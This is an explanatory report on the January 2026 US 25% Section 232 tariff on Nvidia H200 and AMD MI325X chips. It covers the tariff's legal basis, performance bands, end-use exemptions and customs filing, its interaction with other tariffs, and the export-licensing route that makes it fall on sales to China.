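# The January 2026 US tariff of 25% on advanced AI chips bound for China

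## What is the tariff, and where did it come from?

The January 2026 semiconductor tariff is a 25% import duty on a narrow class of AI chips, in practice Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Donald Trump imposed it through Proclamation 11002, signed on 14 January 2026, and it took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day. Nearly every use inside the United States is exempt, including data centres, research, repairs and consumer products. The duty therefore falls on chips that enter the country and then leave, a route the administration set up for sales to China. The operative text, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), defines the taxed chips by technical limits and the exemptions by use, and does not mention China or any other foreign destination. The names of the two chips come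 from a White House fact sheet issued on the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, which does not mention China either.

### The chips, the rules and the agencies

The H200 and the MI325X are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. In December 2025 the H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Reuters, estimated that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were about 1.5 times faster than the H200 at training models and five times faster at running them.

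Nvidia and AMD are American companies that design these chips but rely on other companies to manufacture them. AMD says in its annual report that it relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for all the silicon wafers for its advanced GPUs, and Nvidia's H200 also comes from Taiwan. An H200 sold to a Chinese customer would not normally need to pass through the United States.

Advanced AI chips bound for China can be subject to both export controls and a tariff. Under an export control, the seller needs a government licence before it may send a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences, and its rules cover advanced American-designed chips even when they move between two foreign countries. An export control can therefore stop a sale from Taiwan to China, but it raises no revenue.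 A tariff is a tax on imports, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects from the importer as a percentage of the customs value the importer declares. At 25%, the importer owes $250,000 on a shipment with a customs value of $1 million. The tariff does not apply to goods that never enter the United States.

The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department must first investigate and report. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export licences, runs the investigation. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that Section 232, unlike other American trade laws, does not require the government to show unfair barriers abroad or economic injury at home. Trump had already used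 it against steel, aluminium, cars, copper, timber and trucks, which made the chip order the seventh Section 232 tariff in force.

### Controls on chip sales to China, 2022 to 2025

Before 2018, US policy let firms across the chip industry sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The restrictions relevant here began in August 2022, when the government announced licensing requirements covering exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, according to the company's *2026 Annual Report*. Wider controls followed in October 2022, and an update in October 2023 used performance thresholds to cover more products. The update also covered sales to companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China.

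The export controls had a commercial side from the start. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims: to deny China advanced AI chips, to keep it from finding or making substitutes, and to limit American companies' losses by letting them keep selling less advanced chips. Nvidia sold one such chip, the H20, scaled down for the Chinese market, and AMD sold another, the MI308.

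In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its attached memory) or the speed of its connections to other chips. It imposed a similar requirement on AMD's MI308. As a result, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and AMD took one of about $800 million.

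The ban on sales lasted about three months. In July both companies announced that Washington would let them resume. The Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the change was part of an agreement with China on rare earth magnets. His remark presented export licences, which the government had justified on security grounds, as something to trade.

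### The 15% arrangement

The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on Friday 8 August 2025, the German broadcaster DW reported. The following Monday, Trump confirmed at a press conference that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had first asked for 20%, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies selling sensitive technology. Critics objected that the payments amounted to a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

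Another weakness of the arrangement was that nobody wrote it into law. On Nvidia's earnings call at the end of August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, described the 15% as a government "expectation" and noted that no regulation contained it, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) in Fortune. Kress also told Bloomberg, as relayed by The Asia Business Daily, that Nvidia already had its licences and did not need to pay until a regulation existed.

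The question turned out to involve little money for Nvidia. By the time of its annual report in early 2026, the company had earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under the August licences, and a 15% share of that would be $9 million. Kress had estimated that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in a single quarter if political obstacles cleared, but they did not, and much of the obstruction came from Beijing. In July China's cyberspace regulator had alleged possible "backdoor" security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August Chinese officials were pressing local companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

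AMD sold more, with roughly $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, according to GamesBeat's *AMD reports $10.3B in Q4 revenues, up 34% as AI drives sales*. Fifteen percent of that would be about $58 million. In early December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licences for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

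Neither company's annual report mentions a payment in its account of the arrangement. Months after the deal, both companies wrote that the government had still not published a regulation requiring payment, and both warned investors that a demand for a share of revenue could lead to litigation against them. Given what Kress had said, Nvidia probably paid nothing. AMD's case is less certain, because Su's remark showed that it was prepared to pay but not that it did. Even if both had paid in full on these sales, the government would have received less than $70 million.

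### The December announcement

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China and other countries. He said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, who had responded positively. The government's share would also be larger. The post gave it as "$25%", as reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025), but a White House official confirmed to Reuters that Trump meant 25%.

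The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, until then the most advanced AI chip that American companies could legally sell in China. Trump had called the H20 obsolete when he defended the August deal, but he could not say the same of the H200. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that officials regarded it as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips to China, which Trump had refused to do, and selling nothing, which officials thought would help the Chinese company Huawei win the market for its own AI chips. The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

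On 8 December, Trump did not say how many chips he would allow or give detailed conditions. He said only that the Commerce Department was finalising the arrangement and would take the same approach to AMD, Intel and other companies. The White House official did tell Reuters that the government would collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips came from Taiwan to the United States, where officials would carry out a security review before the chips went on to China.

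The administration had settled on the form of the charge five weeks before the proclamation. In August it had asked for a share of revenue but had no legal means of collecting it. In December it proposed to route the chips through US customs, which already had a procedure for collecting duties. This required a lawful tariff on chips, and a Section 232 investigation that could support one was nearly finished.

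### The Section 232 investigation

BIS had opened that investigation on 1 April 2025, before anyone had proposed a government share of sales to China. It covered imports of all semiconductors, the machines that make them, and the "derivative" products that contain them. The law gives the Commerce Department 270 days to report. It delivered its report to Trump on 22 December, five days before the deadline and two weeks after the H200 announcement.

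The president then has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and Trump took 23. The department had not published the report when he acted, although the statute requires it to release a public version eventually, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out. Readers in January 2026 had only the proclamation's summary of the findings, and could not check the evidence or see how much of the report concerned AI chips.

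According to that summary, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The secretary of commerce found that chips are essential to weapons, radar and military communications, and to all sixteen sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure, including energy, communications and medicine. Losing foreign supply would harm both American industry and the armed forces. The secretary therefore concluded that imports of chips, chipmaking equipment and derivative products threaten to impair national security, and Trump agreed.

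These findings describe dependence on foreign chips, yet the proclamation exempts nearly all the imported chips the country relies on. A single finding about AI connects them to the tariff. The secretary found that imports of AI chips for data centres pose a threat when they do not contribute to "the buildout of the United States technology supply chain". On this reasoning, a chip that goes into an American data centre contributes to that buildout and enters without the duty. The importer pays the duty on a chip that lands for a test and then leaves for China, because that chip does not contribute.

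The secretary recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with chip-producing trade partners and immediately put a 25% tariff on "a very narrow category" of semiconductors. In the second, after the negotiations, it would impose broader tariffs at a significant rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Trump adopted the first phase and wrote that he "may consider" significant tariffs later, depending on how the talks went. He ordered the secretary and the US trade representative to report on the talks by 14 April 2026.

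Trump could have ordered negotiations on chips without also imposing the narrow tariff. On the same day, after a Section 232 investigation of processed critical minerals, he signed a companion order, Proclamation 11001, that called for negotiations on those imports but imposed no tariff. His promise of 8 December explains better than the general findings on supply why he imposed an immediate tariff on chips and limited it to two products on which few American users would ever pay it. White & Case reached the same view from the technical limits and the exemptions, concluding that the tariff appears to implement Trump's announcement.

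### 13 to 15 January 2026

The US changed its export rules before it imposed the tariff. On 13 January BIS released a final rule on licences for chips of the H200 and MI325X class, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). BIS had previously handled applications to sell such chips to China under a policy of denial. Under the new rule it would consider each application on its merits if the exporter met a list of conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States. *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, treats the rule and the tariff as parts of one policy.

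The testing condition requires the seller to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States, which makes them subject to the tariff. The proclamation followed on 14 January, together with the White House fact sheet and CBP's instructions to importers. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that, under the condition and the tariff combined, companies may now export these chips to China or Macau if, among other things, they first import them into the United States and pay the 25% tariff.

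The duty is not legally limited to chips for China. Mayer Brown reads it as covering chips for any customer outside the United States. But a chip for a buyer in France, for example, can ship directly from Taiwan, and its seller has no reason to send it through American customs. The tariff singles out Chinese sales only in combination with the BIS rule, so although its annex applies it to "all countries", it works in practice as a charge on exports to China.

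The duty took effect at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 15 January, the day the Federal Register published the BIS rule. The proclamation appeared there five days later. As soon as the duty took effect, importers had to declare whether their goods met the tariff's technical limits. This requirement covered every shipment in three broad customs categories of computers and computer parts, although most of these shipments contain neither an H200 nor an MI325X.

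## Which chips does the tariff cover?

The 25% duty applies to an imported product only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to one of three categories in the US tariff schedule. It must also be, or contain, a logic chip (one that processes data instead of storing it) whose computing power and memory bandwidth both fall inside one of two narrow bands. A product that meets both conditions may still be exempt because of its end use, for example if it is going into an American data centre.

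### The three customs categories

The US International Trade Commission (USITC) publishes the tariff schedule, which assigns a number to every kind of import. Computers come in a chapter titled *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*, under the name "automatic data processing machines". The proclamation's annex in the Federal Register takes three numbers from that chapter, which USITC words as follows:

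- **8471.50:** "Processing units other than those of subheading 8471.41 or 8471.49". A processing unit may share its housing with one or two of the following: storage, input and output units.
- **8471.80:** "Other units of automatic data processing machines".
- **8473.30:** "Parts and accessories of the machines of heading 8471", meaning computer parts.

Servers tend to fall in the first category and graphics boards in the third, based on two customs rulings. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), CBP classified a rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, with 72 GPUs in 18 trays, under 8471.50. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), it classified a graphics processor housed in an external unit under 8473.30. The ordinary duty on all three categories is zero for most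 countries.

The annex does not list tariff numbers 8471.41 or 8471.49, although some computers under those numbers could hold an H200. Number 8471.41 covers computers with the processor, input unit and output unit in one housing, and 8471.49 covers computers that arrive as a system, for instance with a keyboard and a monitor.

Bare chips fall under heading 8542, which is also missing from the annex. Under the schedule's rules, a part with its own heading is classified there rather than in a general parts category such as 8473.30. An H200 processor not yet mounted on a board would therefore seem to fall outside the tariff, although the annex refers to "a logic integrated circuit" as well as to articles that contain one. The gap probably matters little, because Nvidia sells the H200 as a module or card ready to install in a server.

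### The two performance bands

The annex gives the bands no names. They are labelled here by the product that each one fits.

| Band | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H200 band | above 14,000 and below 17,500 | above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s |
| MI325X band | above 20,800 and below 21,100 | above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s |

The tariff covers a chip only if it meets both limits in the same row. A chip with a TPP of exactly 20,800 is not covered, because the annex requires more than 20,800.

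Under the annex, memory bandwidth includes bandwidth to working memory (DRAM) inside the chip's package and to DRAM mounted separately, but not to memory the chip reaches remotely over a link.

TPP measures computing power with a formula from US export controls:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result, and these operations are most of the work in training or running an AI model. Manufacturers count each as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. In practice, one can multiply the trillions of operations per second listed on a data sheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each of the numbers multiplied.

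Multiplying by bit length puts operations on numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The formula uses a chip's speed on dense matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models compute with. Some chips can skip zeros when a matrix has enough of them in the right pattern, and manufacturers often advertise this faster "sparse" speed. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 data sheet, the chip's speeds without sparsity are half the advertised ones.

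### Working out the TPP of real chips

Nvidia's (2023) data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity, the rate is half that, or 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP. This TPP and the chip's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (4,800 GB/s) put it inside the H200 band. Using the advertised rate without halving it would give a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly suggest that the H200 was too powerful for the tariff.

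Rounding causes a similar problem with the MI325X. In *BIS Reverses Course*, Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, gives the chip's 16-bit speed as 1,300 trillion operations per second and its TPP as 20,800. The tariff applies only above 20,800, so the rounded figure would exempt the chip. The more precise speed usually quoted is 1,307.4 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 20,918, inside the band. The White House clearly regards the chip as covered, since its fact sheet names it.

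The same calculation for other chips gives the results below. The figures for the MI300X, H20 and B200 are widely quoted approximations, but each chip misses a limit by too much for rounding to change the result.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 15,832 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,918 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 13,364 | 4,800 | Outside: TPP too low |
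| Nvidia H100 SXM | 15,832 | 3,350 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 12,104 | 2,000 | Outside: TPP and bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | about 5,300 | Outside: bandwidth too low for the MI325X band |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | about 4,000 | Outside: TPP and bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Outside: TPP and bandwidth too high |

The bands seem designed around two chips, the H200 and the MI325X. The midpoint of the H200 band is a TPP of 15,750 and a bandwidth of 4,750 GB/s, very near the H200's own figures. The midpoint of the MI325X band is a TPP of 20,950 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, even closer to that chip's figures. An alert from ECIA, an association of electronic component companies, quotes the view that the limits are "designed to capture" chips such as these two.

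Whether the tariff covers a chip depends on its memory speed as well as its computing power. The tariff covers the H200 SXM but not the H100 SXM, and the MI325X but not the MI300X. The chips in each pair have the same total processing performance (TPP), but the covered chip is newer and has faster memory.

The B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is more than twice as powerful as the H200 on this measure, but the tariff does not cover it because it exceeds the upper limits. An American company importing B200s for its own data centre therefore does not have to prove that it qualifies for an exemption. It declares that the chips are outside the bands, under a code for which U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets an additional duty of 0%. If the government later allowed Blackwell sales to China, the tariff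 would not apply to those chips unless the president first changed the annex.

### The H200 that may not be covered

Nvidia makes the H200 in two versions. The SXM is a module for specially designed server boards, and the NVL is a card that fits a standard slot. Both have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, but Nvidia lists the NVL's 8-bit speed as 3,341 trillion operations per second with sparsity, about 16% below the SXM's. That gives the NVL a TPP of 13,364, which is below the band's lower limit of 14,000.

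By Nvidia's published figures, the tariff covers the SXM version of the H200 but not the NVL version. However, the annex uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims "for the integrated circuit". If the NVL card carries the same processor as the SXM module, CBP could argue that the SXM's higher figure applies to both. An importer could reply that the card as sold never reaches that speed. The annex does not settle the point, and the proclamation gives no reason for setting the limit at 14,000.

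### Servers and boards that contain a covered chip

The tariff also applies to finished equipment. White & Case reads the annex as covering any product in the three customs categories that contains a component within the technical limits, so a single H200 SXM would make the whole server subject to the tariff.

The annex adds up the TPP of the processing units on each integrated circuit, not across all the circuits in a machine. A server with eight H200 SXM modules is therefore covered because each chip's TPP of 15,832 falls within the bands, even though the machine's combined TPP of 126,656 is above them.

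The duty applies to the full value of the server, because nothing in the annex limits it to the value of the covered chips. On a server with a customs value of $320,000, the importer would owe $80,000, including duty on the casing, the cooling equipment and the ordinary processors. A company selling to China would therefore owe less duty if it brought only the H200 boards through the United States and assembled the servers in China.

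Assembling servers in Mexico would not avoid the tariff. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that a GB300 rack assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese trays could qualify for preferential treatment under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The GB300 is outside the bands, so this tariff does not affect it. But the importer of an H200 server on the same route would owe the 25% on top of any preferential rate, because the annex adds the duty to the rates in free trade agreements.

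### Chips that BIS can license for China without the duty

The January export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses the same two measurements but sets upper limits and no lower ones. It allows review on the merits only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. According to its summary, the rule covers the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips".

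BIS can therefore license some chips for China that the tariff does not cover. The H100, the MI300X and, according to Nvidia's figures, the H200 NVL are all below the two licensing ceilings and outside the two tariff bands. They would still have to enter the United States for testing, but the importer would declare them as outside the tariff's technical limits and pay no additional duty. Chips below the ceilings qualify only for case-by-case review, so BIS may still refuse the licence.

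These chips are fairly close substitutes for the ones the tariff covers. An H100 SXM has the same peak computing power as an H200 SXM, but about 30% less memory bandwidth and 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 141. An MI300X has about 12% less bandwidth than an MI325X. The H200 NVL is the closest substitute, since a buyer loses some computing speed but no memory. If Nvidia could get a licence for it and CBP accepted the lower TPP, avoiding the tariff would save a quarter of the card's customs value.

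The seller could not easily create more substitutes by redesigning a chip to fall just outside a band. According to the summary of the rule, a chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. For each product, BIS also limits the total computing power a seller may send to China to half of what it has shipped to American customers, so the limit for a new chip made only for China would be zero.

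The same cap would leave little room for the H20, even though the chip is far below both ceilings. The cap depends on American sales, and the H20 has few because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market.

The upper limits of the tariff bands are close to the licensing ceilings. The MI325X is about 80 points under the TPP ceiling of 21,000, and its tariff band extends to 21,100. A chip between 21,000 and 21,100 would be subject to the tariff, but BIS would presume against licensing it for China. No chip in the table falls in that range. The lack of lower limits in the licensing rule matters more, because it allows BIS to approve sales of established products that fall below the tariff bands, and the government would receive no 25% share of those sales.

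## Which imports are exempt?

The duty on a covered chip depends on the chip's use, so an importer can owe 25% on one H200 and nothing on an identical one. Section 232 tariffs had for years depended instead on a product's country of origin and tariff number, according to *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), a guide from the customs broker Joffroy Global.

The US tariff schedule already based some duties on how a product is used. Some farm machinery, for example, enters duty-free. But Wilson Sonsini describes most of the uses exempted here as completely new to tariff law.

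### The seven exempt uses

The annex in the Federal Register gives each exempt use its own code, which the importer enters on the customs declaration. All seven uses must take place in the United States.

| Code | Exempt use | Definition in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centres | A facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation |
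| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements | None |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development | Systematic study, or systematic application of knowledge, including work on prototypes |
| 9903.79.06 | Use by startups | An "emerging growth company" under US securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centres | None, but examples include gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars |
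| 9903.79.08 | Civil industrial uses outside data centres | None, but examples include factory robots and industrial machinery |
| 9903.79.09 | Public sector uses | None |

To qualify under this code, a data centre must meet a high threshold of 100 megawatts of new load. A server with eight H200 modules draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts could power about 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips, not counting power for cooling. A 40-megawatt data centre does not qualify. On a strict reading, neither does a large existing data centre that swaps old chips for H200s without drawing more power. The threshold appears only in the annex, while the main text of the proclamation exempts chips for "United States data centers" without a size requirement.

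The operator swapping old chips might instead use the code for repairs and replacements. That code seems to cover a new H200 that replaces a failed one in an American server. It is less clear whether the code covers a faulty H200 that a foreign customer sends to the United States for repair and then takes back.

The research exemption has no size limit, and it defines research broadly enough to include the systematic use of knowledge to produce "useful materials, devices, services or methods". A company training a new AI model in a small data centre could plausibly claim the exemption, while one running a finished model for paying customers would have a weaker case.

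"Startup" here means an emerging growth company, which is broadly one with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. A company loses that status if it passes the revenue limit, issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years, or becomes a large listed company. It also loses it at the end of the financial year in which it reaches five years since first selling shares to the public. The definition sets no limit on age or number of employees, so a private manufacturer founded in 1950 could count as a startup if its revenue was low enough.

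The consumer and civil industrial exemptions are the vaguest. Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Chips to Minerals* (2026) warns that their broad wording leaves it unclear which uses qualify. This matters little for now, because the H200 SXM and the MI325X are data-centre modules that do not go into games consoles, cars or factory robots. The word "civil" probably excludes military production, so a weapons manufacturer would have to claim another exemption, perhaps by arguing that work for the Pentagon is a public sector use. The annex leaves it unclear whether the public sector exemption covers contractors, state governments and public universities as well as federal agencies.

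The proclamation also lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses he decides would strengthen the American technology supply chain or the domestic manufacture of products containing chips. He does not appear to have done so by late August 2026. Gastelum wrote early that month that the rate and the codes had not changed since they were issued, and The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) listed the same seven exemptions on 27 August.

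### What is left to tax

As Wilson Sonsini points out, none of the exemptions covers chips that leave the country after testing in the United States. A seller who described the testing as research would still be importing the chips to sell them abroad. The export rule also only requires the laboratory to test a representative sample of each shipment, so most of the chips would not be tested.

White & Case concludes that the duty is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the United States, but the exemptions as defined don't cover every domestic use. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue buys H200s to run a customer-service model in its own 40-megawatt data centre. The bank is not a startup or a public body, its data centre is below the 100-megawatt minimum, and the consumer and industrial exemptions exclude data centres. Unless it could describe the work as research, it would owe the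 duty. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asks the government to remove the 100-megawatt minimum in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026).

A distributor that imports H200s before finding a buyer has a similar problem because it cannot yet name a use. Both the bank and the distributor could avoid the duty by buying Blackwell chips, which are outside the tariff's technical limits.

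The duty has had little effect on American imports overall. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, although the duty would not have applied to equipment outside its technical limits anyway.

### Claiming an exemption

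On the day of the proclamation, U.S. Customs and Border Protection sent importers and customs brokers a message (CSMS 67400472) on how to fill in their declarations. For any product in the three customs categories, the importer reports the ordinary tariff number and one of nine codes, from 9903.79.01 to 9903.79.09. The first code means the 25% tariff is due, and the second means the product is outside the technical limits. The other seven are for the exempt uses.

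The importer normally reports the value of the goods under the ordinary tariff number, and each duty under the code that imposes it. When several special tariffs apply, the importer must list their codes in a set order, with the ordinary tariff number last.

The message does not require a certificate, contract or other proof of use. The proclamation allows the commerce secretary to require "end-use certifications" through a notice in the Federal Register, and in January Troutman Pepper Locke expected such notices. Gastelum's guide, written nearly seven months later, still bases its filing instructions on the January message and mentions no required certificate.

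Importers nevertheless have reason to keep evidence for their exemption claims. Snell & Wilmer's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) warns that CBP is paying more attention to these claims and may audit even importers who have followed the rules. Customs law also penalises false statements on a declaration, including careless ones. The maximum penalty is generally twice the unpaid duty for negligence and four times for gross negligence. For fraud, it is the domestic value of the goods.

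Gastelum recommends a statement of use signed by the person who decides where the chips will go, dated before the import and specific to the shipment. The customs broker who files the declaration usually does not know how the chips will be used, and the manager who knows rarely deals with customs. For a data centre, useful records might include the purchase order, the delivery address and an agreement with the power company showing more than 100 megawatts of new load.

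### If the use changes after import

CBP's message does not cover a change of use. White & Case suggests a comparison with the rules for other goods whose duty depends on actual use. Under those rules, the importer must intend the exempt use at the time of import, the goods must go to that use, and the importer must supply proof within three years. CBP's guidance does not make clear whether the same conditions apply to the chip tariff.

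If they do, an importer that declares H200s for a Virginia data centre but diverts them to China before installing them would owe the 25%. The importer would also need an export licence. Liability is less clear for a chip that runs in Virginia for a year before its owner sells it abroad, because the chip did go to the exempt use and the annex sets no minimum period for keeping it there.

The opposite change could also be costly. Suppose an importer pays the duty on chips meant for China, then loses the sale and sells them to an American data centre instead. That use is exempt, but the importer did not intend it when the chips arrived, so it would have no clear right to a refund under the actual-use rules.

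### Three identical shipments

Three hypothetical shipments of H200 SXM boards from Taiwan each have a customs value of $10 million. All three belong in category 8473.30 and differ only in their planned use.

| Planned use | Code | Additional duty |
|---|---|---|
| A new 300-megawatt AI data centre in Virginia | 9903.79.03 | $0 |
| A US startup with $50 million in annual revenue | 9903.79.06 | $0 |
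| Testing in the United States, then sale to a Chinese company | 9903.79.01 | $2.5 million |

The Virginia importer's exemption depends on the size of the building. If the project added only 60 megawatts of load, the code in the table would not apply, and the importer would owe $2.5 million unless it qualified for another exemption.

The startup's exemption depends on who uses the chips, so the startup could install them in a small data centre. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if a large cloud company imports the chips and rents them to startups. The startups would use the computing power, but the cloud company would own and operate the hardware. The annex does not define which one counts as the user.

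The importer owes the duty on the third shipment, even if the chips spend only a few days in the country, because none of the seven end-use codes fits this sale. Wilson Sonsini notes that some goods may be exempt under special entry provisions in Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule.

One delivery can also contain chips for different uses. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advises importers to separate exempt and taxable goods in their purchasing and logistics. If 60% of a $10 million delivery were for Virginia and 40% for China, an importer that reported the two parts separately would owe $1 million, which is 25% of the $4 million bound for China.

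### How the duty combines with other tariffs

Under the proclamation, an importer who pays the 25% tariff on a product does not also pay other Section 232 tariffs that cover it, such as the one on aluminium. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, this relief applies to goods filed under 9903.79.01. An importer who brings in a server without the chip tariff, under the data-centre code, therefore cannot use this relief to avoid a metals tariff that covers the casing.

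In January 2026, goods subject to the 25% duty were also exempt from most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These included the "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries and separate tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico, India and Brazil. White & Case listed the Brazilian tariff as still payable, but the annex and CBP's message exclude it for goods subject to the 25% duty.

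Law firms and brokers also disagreed about whether covered chips are subject to tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the government uses against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. Wilson Sonsini wrote that the chips were broadly exempt from recent Section 301 tariffs. Gastelum's guide says they were not, and the official texts support the guide. The proclamation adds the 25% tariff to other duties unless it provides otherwise, and Section 301 tariffs are not on its list of tariffs that the new one replaces.

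The Supreme Court ruled against the emergency-powers tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, making much of the January stacking rule obsolete. Those tariffs stopped applying to goods entered from 24 February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), but Section 232 and Section 301 tariffs continued. The 25% chip duty remained in force under the same codes.

The administration replaced the emergency tariffs with other broad tariffs, first a temporary surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act and then tariffs under Section 301. The White House's *Annex I* (2026) set the surcharge at 10% and exempted semiconductor articles. It separately exempted the three customs categories used in the chip tariff, so an H200 for an American data centre was exempt from both the surcharge and the 25% tariff.

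The surcharge expired on 24 July. EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026) reports that the government introduced new duties of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 economies the same day, saying those economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour. For most Taiwanese goods with an ordinary duty below 10%, the ordinary and new duties now total 10%, but semiconductor articles are again exempt, according to CBP's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026).

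For a Taiwanese H200, the broad tariffs in each period worked as follows:

| Date of entry in 2026 | Broad tariff | H200 that pays the 25% | H200 with an end-use exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January to 23 February | Reciprocal tariff | Exempt | Exempt if in category 8473.30, under an older product exemption |
| 24 February to 23 July | 10% surcharge | Exempt | Exempt |
| From 24 July | 10% forced-labour duty | Exempt | Depends on the product lists and the meaning of "semiconductor articles" |

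The last entry matters to American buyers. If the forced-labour exemption for semiconductor articles covered only chips subject to the 25% tariff, an H200 for the Virginia data centre would be exempt only if it were on the list of excluded products. Otherwise, its importer would owe 10% on a chip that the January proclamation exempts from the 25% tariff.

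## How does an import tariff reach chips sold to China?

The tariff applies because US export controls effectively require chips made abroad to enter the United States before they go to China. Under its January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives sellers a realistic chance of a licence only if a laboratory in the United States tests the chips and they are then shipped to China from there. Importing the chips triggers the duty, which a company would not owe if it flew an H200 directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Shanghai.

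Two provisions of the rule produce this result. One limits the more favourable licensing policy to exports from the United States. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to send the same chips to China from any other country. The other requires the test to take place in the United States. With only the testing requirement, a seller could send a few samples to an American laboratory and ship the rest directly from Taiwan.

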